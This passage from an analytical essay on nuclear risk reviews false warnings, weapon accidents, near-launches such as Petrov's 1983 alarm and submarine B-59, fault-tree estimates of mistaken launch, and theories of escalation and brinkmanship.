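Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the false alarms from declassified papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Different command posts saw different numbers, and one screen probably showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference 24 minutes after the first false reading, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. On 6 June, while engineers were running the same equipment to find the fault, the false numbers returned and bomber crews started their engines again.

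Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. They said the duty officer held the late conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous. The officers had sensor data showing that no attack was under way, yet they took half an hour to close the matter because their checklists had no entry for a display that nobody trusted. He expects the same difficulty if the display comes from an AI system. GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages of this period "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators were probably right about the risk of a launch that week, when relations with Moscow were poor but neither side expected war. Their argument is less reassuring for a time of crisis,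 such as the week of the Duluth bear incident.

NORAD removed missile numbers from its test message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

One of these two alarms reached the White House. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Podvig dates it to June 1980. The hour fits June better, since that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and one screen showed 2,020 missiles. But Gates blamed exercise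 tapes, which fits November. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and one of them may have merged the two events.

### Petrov and Able Archer, 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported a missile launch in the United States, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the likely cause was sunlight. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept out unwanted light. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and high clouds over a base in Montana lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

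Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, so he did not treat the attack as real. He also distrusted the satellites, which had joined the warning system only that year. Accounts differ on whether he reported a false alarm to his superiors or simply did not pass the warning on. Forden and colleagues think the computers may have alerted the General Staff automatically. If so, he could only have told them that the warning was wrong.

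Analysts also disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Blair thought this was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war, because the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. Podvig argues that at least three higher command centres would have assessed the warning, and that radars would have found nothing some fifteen minutes later. He also told Russia Matters, in *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil before launching. If so, the worst outcome of a confirmed warning would have been an order preparing the forces to retaliate. This casts doubt on the popular claim that Petrov saved the world, but his judgement was still valuable. Andropov was seriously ill and deeply suspicious of Washington,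 so a confirmed warning might have led to decisions that standard procedure did not cover.

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its officers practised using nuclear weapons in Europe. The danger this time was that Soviet leaders would take the exercise as cover for a real attack, even without a sensor failure. Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general responsible for air force intelligence in Europe, advised against raising the alert of Western forces in response, and the exercise then ended on schedule.

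A secret American review from 1990 concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported. The historian Simon Miles argues that there was no war scare and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack in November 1983. The Soviet alert is well documented, but an alert can be a routine precaution, so it is weak evidence that anyone in Moscow was considering a first strike.

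### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Its path resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Such a missile could have been meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Within minutes, the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

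President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's flight with his generals. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, believes the generals advised him to launch. According to a former Russian diplomat, the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the crews at the missile bases.

Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and he rates the danger at three out of ten. Russia Matters suggests that Russia, which was fighting badly in Chechnya, may have exaggerated the incident to remind the West of its nuclear power, and that the officers who ran the warning system may have exaggerated it to keep another service from taking the system over. Yeltsin's own statement is the main evidence that he faced a decision, and he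 had a reason to make it sound dramatic.

### An estimate of mistaken launch

Barrett and colleagues turned this history into a yearly probability with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine into a disaster. At the top is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false warning. It can happen in a calm period or in a crisis, so the tree adds those two risks. In either period, several things have to go wrong together. A serious false alarm must occur, officers must pass it up to the leader, and the leader must decide to launch. The tree multiplies the rate of alarms by the chances of the later failures:

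yearly rate = sum over types of false alarm of (alarms per year × chance of reaching the leader × chance of launch)

In a crisis, a false warning may also reach the leader if officers cannot resolve an ordinary missile display conference in time. From 1977 to 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 of these conferences a year on possible threats. At the average rate of about 143 a year, each country would hold about eight in a three-week crisis. The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one government blames on the other, but this adds little to the total.

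Very few of the inputs come from direct observation. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a crisis like the one over Cuba between zero and 6 percent, most likely 2 percent, and its length between 13 and 30 days. No leader has launched on a false warning, so they used a standard method for estimating the chance of events that have not happened. It gives an average chance of launch of one half in a crisis, based on no cases, and one third in calm periods, based on one case. They then ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values from each range.

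They did this for two cases. In the one they call Danger Calm, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In Safe Calm, leaders would believe one only during a crisis.

| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Average | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Calm | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| Safe Calm | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a few pessimistic combinations give very high results. Crises account for about half of the average risk in Danger Calm, although on these assumptions the two countries would be in crisis for a long-run average of only about 14 hours a year. The results depend most on decision times, the number of serious alarms, the share of apparent attacks that come from submarines, and the chance that a leader would launch.

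These numbers are fragile. The only calm-period case is the Norwegian rocket of 1995. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, there are no cases left, and the method's average chance of launch in calm periods rises from one third to one half, even though the incident was less dangerous than assumed. The model also treats the Russian warning system as equivalent to the American one. If Russia waits for explosions on its territory before launching, most of the Russian share of the risk disappears. But since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile attack as grounds for nuclear use, so it at least permits an earlier launch.

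The false-alarm figures are American and more than forty years old, because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. Since then, better computers may have made false alarms rarer, or new sensors may have added new kinds. Barrett and colleagues calculated that the 37 years without a mistaken launch from 1975 to 2012 are strong evidence only against yearly risks of one above 8 percent. If the risk were a steady 2 percent a year, there would still be a 47 percent chance of going 37 years without a mistaken launch.

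Later work has widened the range of scenarios more than it has improved the data. In a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Barrett published simple fault trees for three pathways to a mistaken war between the United States and Russia. He noted that the American government did not appear to have a method it used consistently to assess this risk. The 2018 model by Baum and colleagues includes false alarms among 14 connected scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin.

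### China, India and Pakistan

The percentages above cover only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. China is the most important omission because it is building an early-warning system. If it adopts launch on warning, Chinese false alarms will become a third source of mistaken launches, and American records from the 1970s are little help in estimating how often those alarms would occur. New systems also fail in ways their operators have never seen, as Petrov's satellites did in their first year.

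Missiles could fly between India and Pakistan in less than ten minutes, and neither country is known to have satellites that detect launches. Their leaders would therefore have less warning than American or Russian leaders expect from land-based missiles. Pakistan keeps its warheads in storage, so a false warning there would be more likely to make officers move weapons out than launch them. If India took that move for the start of an attack, its canistered missiles would let it respond quickly.

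## Weapon accidents and launches without authority: the record

Even without a false warning, a damaged bomb could cause a nuclear explosion by accident, or the people who hold nuclear weapons could use them without permission. No case of either is publicly known. How reassuring that is depends on how close the known incidents came to either outcome and how many other incidents remain secret.

### The official count

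American officials call a serious accident with a nuclear weapon a "broken arrow". The Pentagon's first public list, in 1968, had 17. It grew to 27 in 1977 and to 32 in 1980, its latest update according to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014). An explosion in an Arkansas missile silo prompted the 1980 version (Unredacted, *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, 2013).

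The list covers only American accidents, and not all of those. Maggelet and Oskins note that it omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, although the Pentagon had told the press about at least two of them. A commentary reprinted with the summaries in *U.S. Department of Defense Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980* calls them "incomplete, uneven, and vague". One summary places a 1959 fire on a nuclear-armed fighter at a base in the Pacific region. A Japanese newspaper identified the base as Osan, in South Korea, only in 2016. A much broader count from the 1970s, cited in the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

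According to Reese, who compiled the official summaries for a military medical course, none of the listed accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion, and only two spread nuclear material widely. Many of the early accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion because the nuclear core was not inside the bomb. That protection disappeared in the late 1950s, when the United States introduced weapons with the core sealed inside so that crews could use them faster.

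In August 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the chance of such a weapon exploding by accident "approaches zero". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that works on weapon safety, were less confident. In a 1959 study, described in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), they called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because weapons that are ready for war cannot be perfectly safe. They also warned that an accidental explosion might look like the start of a surprise attack.

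### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

In the 1960s, American bombers armed with nuclear weapons flew around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One broke up near Goldsboro in January 1961 while carrying two four-megaton bombs, each roughly 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The parachute of one bomb opened. The breakup of the aircraft had pulled out pins that a crew member would normally have to remove, and the bomb went through nearly all of its arming steps as it fell. It did not explode because one switch was still set to "safe".

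The other bomb's parachute failed, and the bomb broke up on impact. Investigators found its switch in the "armed" position, but the impact that turned the switch had also broken it, and the bomb had skipped an earlier step in the sequence. The National Security Archive at first reported that this second bomb had come closer to exploding, then corrected itself within days. The second bomb is still alarming evidence that a crash could turn the same kind of switch that had protected the first.

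Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (KVPR, 2013). He was reviewing a popular account of the accident and corrected several of its exaggerations, including the size of the bombs (Alex Wellerstein, *The Final Switch*, 2013), which makes his agreement on the main point more convincing. Jones counted three failures among four safety devices (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), while Baum and colleagues count five among six. By either count, only one device did not fail, and switches of this type had failed in other incidents.

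In January 1966 a bomber collided with its refuelling aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. One of the bomber's four nuclear bombs fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took almost three months to find and recover it. The other three fell on land. Their conventional explosives went off on impact in two of them, according to the Pentagon, or in all three, according to the National Security Archive. The blasts scattered plutonium over the area but caused no nuclear explosion. Designers had by then adopted the principle that explosives set off at a single point should not start a nuclear reaction, and this safeguard worked at Palomares.

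Two years later another bomber crashed on the sea ice near the American base at Thule, in Greenland. One crew member died, and all four bombs broke up and spread radioactive debris. One uranium component was never found, which led to a BBC report that an entire bomb was missing. The Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen has argued convincingly that all four bombs were destroyed. After the Thule crash, which came seven years after Goldsboro, the Pentagon stopped flying nuclear weapons on routine airborne alert.

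### Damascus and Minot

An accident at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 prompted the 1980 list. An airman working in the silo dropped a heavy socket, which pierced the missile's fuel tank. Hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one airman and injuring others. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo (*Nuclear Weapons Accidents*), and it landed about 200 yards away. The warhead's safety features worked, and it did not explode or leak radioactive material.

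Recovering a weapon after an accident can also be dangerous. In December 1964, a warhead came loose from its missile in South Dakota and fell about 75 feet to the floor of the silo. In a report that the National Security Archive published in 2022, Sandia warned that removing the warhead carelessly could also have had serious consequences.

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles on to a bomber. The missiles were supposed to have had their nuclear warheads removed, but several people who should have checked did not. The bomber flew them to Barksdale, in Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours. No one noticed the mistake for about a day and a half. The following year the defence secretary removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, partly because of this incident.

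The warheads were never close to exploding, because nobody had tried to arm them. But the system for keeping track of weapons at Minot failed, and guards cannot protect a warhead from theft if they think it is somewhere else.

### An Indian missile lands in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian supersonic cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the border. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. According to Pakistan's military, radar operators detected it over India at 6.43 p.m. It first headed towards an Indian test range, then turned and hit the ground at 6.50.

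India said nothing in public for two days, until Pakistan had announced the crash. It then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, after an inquiry, it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. The air force reportedly later told a court that the crew had wrongly left the missiles connected to their launcher. If so, the cause was more like that of the Minot incident than a technical malfunction, because people had skipped a step meant to prevent the accident.

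Pakistan has never fully explained why it did not respond. The flight lasted less than seven minutes, so the missile crashed before leaders could have decided anything. By then they knew that there was only one missile, that it had not exploded, and that relations with India were fairly calm. A country would be unlikely to start a war with a single unarmed missile, and Petrov reasoned similarly about five missiles in 1983. Press reports citing unnamed officials said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something seemed amiss, and that India had not used the hotline between the two countries' military commanders.

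This was an unintended launch by one nuclear-armed state into another, the kind of accident people fear most, and it ended in a diplomatic protest. That outcome depended heavily on timing. In May 2025, when India was striking Pakistani air bases, the same missile would have looked like another attack.

### Submarine B-59

Each of the four Soviet submarines that sailed for Cuba on 1 October 1962 carried one nuclear torpedo, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy, which was hunting them, did not know this. On 24 October Washington notified Moscow that US ships would drop small practice charges to signal submarines to surface. The submarine captains later said they never received the notice (National Security Archive, 2012), but Peace News writes that one of the four submarines, B-59, did. Even with the notice, a crew under water could hardly have told practice charges from real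 ones.

By 27 October B-59 had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were almost flat, and the temperature on board was at least 45 degrees Celsius. The best-known description of what followed is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by a signals intelligence officer, which Alexander Mozgovoi published in a 2002 book. According to Orlov, Captain Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready after an especially loud explosion. He shouted that the war might already have started and that "We will die but we will sink them all". He then controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

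Orlov describes a consultation rather than a refusal by Arkhipov. In 2002, when the incident came up at a conference in Havana, press coverage spread the story that Arkhipov had vetoed a launch the other two officers wanted. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that several of the other submarine captains did not believe Savitsky had given even the first order.

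A second account puts the greatest danger after the submarine had surfaced. An American aircraft flew low over it at night, shining searchlights and firing alongside. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow way down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The National Security Archive, which set out this version in 2022, adds that the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In the Peace News version, which draws on the historian Serhii Plokhy, Savitsky had already reached the control room and preparations had begun when Arkhipov shouted down to stop them.

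Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in a 1997 talk that appears in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He confirmed that the aircraft had blinded the captain, and said that a commander in that position might have dived by instinct and assumed that war had begun. He mentioned neither an order about the nuclear torpedo nor his own role. But he was angry that a newspaper had revealed the story and considered its publication an attack on the Soviet armed forces, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

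The claim that B-59 was never close to a launch comes from an interview with the submarine's communications officer, which the historian Svetlana Savranskaya reported in 2007. Orlov likewise thought that an accident with the torpedo was a bigger danger than a deliberate shot, because the crew was exhausted and machinery was failing. Savranskaya herself, however, argued in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) that conditions might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

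Most likely, Savitsky gave, or began to give, an order to prepare the torpedo, and Arkhipov helped calm him. There is no good evidence that Savitsky ordered anyone to fire. But most of these accounts date from more than thirty years later, and of the men who described the scene on the tower, only Arkhipov was there.

It is also unclear whether a launch would have been unauthorised. The captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack breached the hull. On another submarine, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, but the officer guarding it told him that headquarters had to give permission first. Shumkov later said he had only wanted to impress his political officer and would never have fired it, "because we would go up with it if we did". Savitsky might still have believed, from the oral instructions,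 that he was obeying orders. A two-person rule gives less protection when both officers think they are allowed to fire than when one officer knows he is breaking the rules.

### Interceptors over Alaska and missiles on Okinawa

Also on 27 October, Charles Maultsby, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane, lost his way near the North Pole because the northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. He strayed about 300 miles into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the crisis, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, small weapons meant to destroy bombers, and each pilot could arm and fire them alone. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska, and the two groups of fighters never met.

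No pilot tried to fire, so this was not an attempted unauthorised launch. But a frightened pilot in a dogfight might have used the most powerful weapon he had. His superiors had given him the ability to fire it with no lock or second person to stop him, and relied entirely on his discipline. The nuclear explosion would have been tiny by nuclear standards, but it would have happened over or near Soviet territory on the most dangerous day of the crisis.

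The evidence is much weaker for an incident on the Japanese island of Okinawa the next day. John Bordne, who had served there with an American missile unit, said decades later that crews received an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles. By his account, the order looked wrong because American forces were not at the highest state of alert, as they should have been before a launch. When the crews asked about this, headquarters withdrew the order. Other veterans of the unit have said the incident never happened, and no known document confirms it.

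If Bordne is right, the crews would have been obeying what looked like a valid order, though nobody with authority had meant to send it. This is a different kind of failure from an unauthorised launch, and coded locks offer little protection against it if the codes arrive with the order.

### Weapons in a coup

During a coup, officers may disagree about who the lawful authority is. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized power in Algiers to stop Algeria becoming independent. France had a nuclear device at a test site in the Algerian desert, and one of the rebels, Maurice Challe, reportedly asked the general in charge there not to explode it. France detonated it on 25 April, as the putsch was collapsing. Accounts differ on whether the government hurried the test to keep the device out of rebel hands. The rebels could have gained leverage by seizing it, but hardly a usable weapon,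 since it was experimental and needed specialists to set it off.

During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters cut off President Gorbachev, and his nuclear briefcase stopped working. Baum and colleagues write that control may have passed to the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev. For a few days, it was therefore unclear who could have ordered a Soviet launch. A crew that received a properly coded order could not have known whether it came from the president or the plotters.

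The coup attempt in Turkey in July 2016 raised fears that nuclear weapons could be stolen. The Incirlik air base held about 50 American nuclear bombs, according to estimates at the time, and rebel pilots used refuelling aircraft from the base. The Turkish government arrested the base's Turkish commander and cut off mains electricity to the base for about a week. The bombs had coded locks and were kept in underground vaults with American guards. There is no sign that anyone tried to take them. Locks and vaults delay thieves, but an army that controlled the base for weeks would have had much more time to get past them than burglars would.

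Weapons have also become more usable without a coup. According to Baum and colleagues, Israeli teams assembled their country's first makeshift nuclear bombs as war approached in 1967, apparently without specific orders from political or military leaders. Nobody tried to use the bombs, but assembling them was a step towards nuclear use that one would expect a government to decide on.

### How much the clean record can prove

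No state has disclosed an unauthorised nuclear launch. One could have stayed secret if the missile failed or its warhead did not explode. A nuclear explosion is much less likely to have stayed secret, since other countries' instruments would probably have detected it. Secrecy therefore mainly hides near misses, which analysts need to know about to judge the size of the risk. The Soviet submarine commanders, for example, kept the B-59 incident quiet for more than thirty years.

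Most of the evidence is American. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have led towards nuclear war, and they expect that they found a larger share of American incidents than of other countries', because the United States is relatively open. The other nuclear-armed states have published no list comparable to the Pentagon's, though some of their accidents are public. The Soviet submarine *Komsomolets* sank in 1989 with two nuclear torpedoes, and a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. The American figures could be too high for other states, most of which never kept armed bombers in the air, or too low for states with cruder weapons.

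None of the 32 American accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but this is strong evidence only against risks above about 9 percent per accident. If each accident had carried an independent 9 percent chance of one, there would still have been a 5 percent chance that none occurred. If only half of the weapons could have produced a nuclear explosion at all, the limit rises from 9 to about 17 percent.

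The safety standard that American officials adopted around 1968 was far stricter. It allowed a one-in-a-million risk of accidental detonation per year across an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. The United States had about one serious accident a year between 1950 and 1980, so meeting this standard would have required a risk of about one in a million per accident. Confirming that figure from experience alone would take about three million accidents, so engineers have to calculate it. But in the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found that they could not predict how some weapons would behave in a fire or a crash. William Stevens, who spent some thirty years on weapon safety, concluded in a history of Sandia's work that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

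An accidental explosion would lead to nuclear war only if a government mistook it for an attack and retaliated. If such an explosion had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and one in 100 explosions led to retaliation, the yearly risk of war would be one in 100,000, though a crisis could raise both numbers. By contrast, an unauthorised torpedo from B-59 would have hit American ships without anyone first mistaking an accident for an attack.

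### Can safeguards make accidents more likely?

Scott Sagan wrote *The Limits of Safety* to test two theories about dangerous organisations. Optimists think an organisation can be almost free of accidents if its leaders put safety first, train people well, learn from mistakes and add backups for everything important. Pessimists, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, think serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Sagan expected the nuclear record to favour the optimists, but the incidents he found persuaded him that the pessimists were closer to the truth.

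Thule is his most striking example. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber flying near the base's early-warning radar as a safeguard, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But this also brought four hydrogen bombs close to the radar. If one had exploded in the crash, the radar would have gone silent, sensors would have signaled a nuclear explosion, and the bomber whose crew was supposed to explain what had happened would have been destroyed. Officers in the United States would have seen what they expected to see at the start of a Soviet attack.

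Backups can also make people careless. Suppose three inspectors check a weapon, and each would find nine errors in ten. If they work independently, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If each relaxes because the other two are checking, and finds only half the errors, one in eight gets through, which is more than the one in ten that a single careful inspector would miss. Something like this seems to have happened at Minot, where several crews handled the missiles and each could assume that an earlier one had checked them.

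People may also remove safeguards that get in the way. Sagan found that, during the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana improvised a way around the normal procedure that let them launch a new missile independently. They apparently wanted to get it ready for war as quickly as possible, not to disobey anyone. Such behavior is expected under the always/never dilemma, because a crisis makes "always" feel more urgent than "never".

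In *“On the brink”—really?*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been careful, that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", and that avoiding disaster was therefore not a matter of luck. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* covers much the same history but argues that the world has been lucky, and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol.

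They disagree partly about what "close" means. At Goldsboro, one switch prevented an explosion, so the danger depended on how reliable that switch was. If it would have worked 999 times in 1,000, the chance of an explosion was one in 1,000; if it would have worked nine times in ten, the chance was one in ten. Engineers put several safety devices in a bomb because they expect some to fail, so the design can be working as intended even when only the last one holds. But the same switch in the other bomb had turned to "armed", which makes it hard to believe that the switch was extremely reliable in a crash.

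Tertrais's argument is stronger for decisions than for accidents. Careful people can dismiss a false alarm or calm an angry captain, and they repeatedly did. But no amount of care could help once the bomber over Goldsboro had broken up. And if safety depends on someone like Arkhipov being in the right place, it matters a great deal whether most officers would have acted as he did, which one case can't show.

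The military learned from accidents, as the optimists would expect, but slowly. It ended the airborne alerts, and newer weapons have better protection against fire and crashes. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems and needed to be changed or retired. Sandia's staff brought burned and crushed weapon parts to briefings, and some defence officials reacted angrily. Senior officials preferred further studies and gradual improvements, partly because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. Doubts about the warhead of one bomber-carried missile lasted until 1990. That year, after pressure from a senator and a newspaper report, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

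## From a small conflict to nuclear use

Locks and two-person rules can stop an officer from using a nuclear weapon alone, but they do little to stop a government that is losing a war from using one. A border dispute or a terrorist attack can lead to a crisis, then to fighting, and then to nuclear use. Most conflicts end in the early stages, so the risk depends on how often crises occur and how often each stage leads to the next.

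### Multiplying along the chain

For one pair of rivals, the yearly rate of nuclear use by this route is:

crises per year × chance that a crisis leads to war × chance that a war leads to nuclear use

Suppose two rivals have a serious crisis every five years, one crisis in ten leads to war, and one war in twenty leads to nuclear use. The risk of nuclear use is then 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/20, or 0.1 percent a year, which is the figure assumed earlier for each rival pair. The two countries would fight a war about once in 50 years and use nuclear weapons about once in 1,000 years. Halving any one of the three fractions would halve the risk.

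The rate of crises is the easiest of the three to check. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) counts May 2025 as the sixth militarised crisis between India and Pakistan since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. That is one every four and a half years, close to the rate in the example.

The chance of war is harder to estimate because it depends on what counts as a war. Christopher Clary, in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), finds only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear-armed states: the border clashes between China and the Soviet Union in 1969, the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999, and the fighting of May 2025. Two of the six India-Pakistan crises are among these, which suggests a chance of one in three rather than one in ten. With the last number unchanged, the risk for that pair rises to almost 0.4 percent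 a year.

History provides very little evidence about the chance that a small conflict leads to nuclear use. None of the three conflicts led to it, but even if each had carried a 20 percent chance, there would have been a 51 percent chance of seeing no nuclear use in all three. Three cases are therefore too few to show whether the chance is 5 percent or 20 percent.

An average also hides large differences between wars. Suppose nine wars in ten are border fights with a 1 percent chance of nuclear use, and the tenth threatens a government's survival and has a 41 percent chance. The average is still one in twenty, but more than four-fifths of the risk comes from the tenth war.

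### How fighting could turn nuclear

Some strategists call limited nuclear use by a losing government "escalating to de-escalate". The losing side's leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the winning side's leader then decides whether to stop or retaliate. The gamble makes most sense if the loser cares much more about the outcome than the winner does. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker than India's, openly relies on the threat of nuclear use. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) says a large Indian ground attack across the border would cross one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines.

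Escalation can also be inadvertent, as when an air force bombs an airfield without knowing that the enemy keeps nuclear weapons there. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes this from accidental escalation, which results from a malfunction, human error or loss of control over forces. A stray missile that hit the same airfield would be an example.

The political scientist Barry Posen developed the idea in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, about a possible war in Europe. To win a conventional war, NATO might have attacked Soviet air defences and hunted Soviet submarines in northern waters. Both steps would have left Soviet nuclear forces more exposed, even if NATO had wanted to keep the war conventional. Whoever approves the targets makes the decision that matters here, and that may be an admiral who does not think of it as a nuclear decision.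 Threats can't deter such a step, because nobody intends the escalation.

This is most likely where conventional and nuclear forces share bases, radars or communications, known as entanglement. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, pointed out in 2018 that American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also help to defend against conventional missiles, so an opponent might attack them for purely conventional reasons. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, argued in 2017 that an American conventional campaign against China could damage Chinese nuclear forces and command links, and that Chinese leaders might then fear the United States was trying to disarm them. In such a case, the leader whose radars or missiles are being destroyed has to decide how to respond while guessing what the attacker is trying to do.

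Better technology could make this fear more common. Horowitz and colleagues write that machine learning might in principle help conventional forces find mobile missiles, and that uncrewed vehicles might shadow nuclear-armed submarines. A weaker state could fear for its arsenal even if these systems worked badly.

The pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them falls mainly on the leaders of states with small or exposed arsenals. The same pressure gives a stronger opponent a reason to disarm them first. D'Ambruoso (2023), in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, doubts that leaders act on such reasoning. For example, the United States has not tried to disarm North Korea, although US forces are far stronger. He is probably right about calm periods, but during a bombing campaign the weaker side's leader would much more readily believe that a disarming strike was coming.

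The same fear can cause a leader to give commanders the authority to use nuclear weapons, and one officer near the front could then make the decision. That officer might know little about the wider war and be about to lose the weapons to advancing enemy troops. This danger is greatest for short-range weapons because they have to be close to the fighting.

Several of these things can happen in one war. An attack on an airfield might cut a communications line. The defending leader might take this for the start of a disarming strike and delegate authority to use nuclear weapons, and a commander under fire might then fire one. At least three people in this example make decisions that lead towards nuclear use, but only the commander decides to fire a nuclear weapon.

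### Raising the risk on purpose

A nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is close to suicide, so a threat to launch one deliberately is hard to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can still make a credible threat by doing things that make losing control more likely, such as putting forces on alert or fighting a limited war. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Strategists use the term brinkmanship for a contest in which two states raise the risk this way, each hoping that the other will find the danger intolerable first.

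Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. The inequality given earlier for a first strike can also describe this limit. If prevailing gains G, backing down costs D and nuclear war costs L, a leader presses on as long as the risk still to be run, r, is small enough:

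r < (G + D) / (G + L)

Suppose that, for both sides, prevailing is worth 1 and nuclear war is worth -199. A state that loses 1 by backing down will accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 1 percent, and a state that loses 9 will accept up to 5 percent. If both states knew these limits, the less resolute one would back down at once, since it could not win. Powell concludes that crises of this kind occur only when the two sides are uncertain which of them is more resolute.

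A long crisis can also lead a leader past this limit in small steps. When deciding on each step, the leader does not count the risks already survived. A leader with a limit of 1 percent who keeps expecting the opponent to give way after one more step could therefore accept a 1 percent risk five times, for a total risk of nearly 5 percent.

Critics of the theory point out that leaders in real crises are usually very reluctant to take risks. Powell replies that leaders can be reluctant to raise the risk and even more reluctant to back down. They also don't need to seem insane, as Nixon tried to. But leaders control only how much danger they create, and a submarine captain or a radar crew may then make the decision that turns it into a disaster.

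### Cuba, 1962

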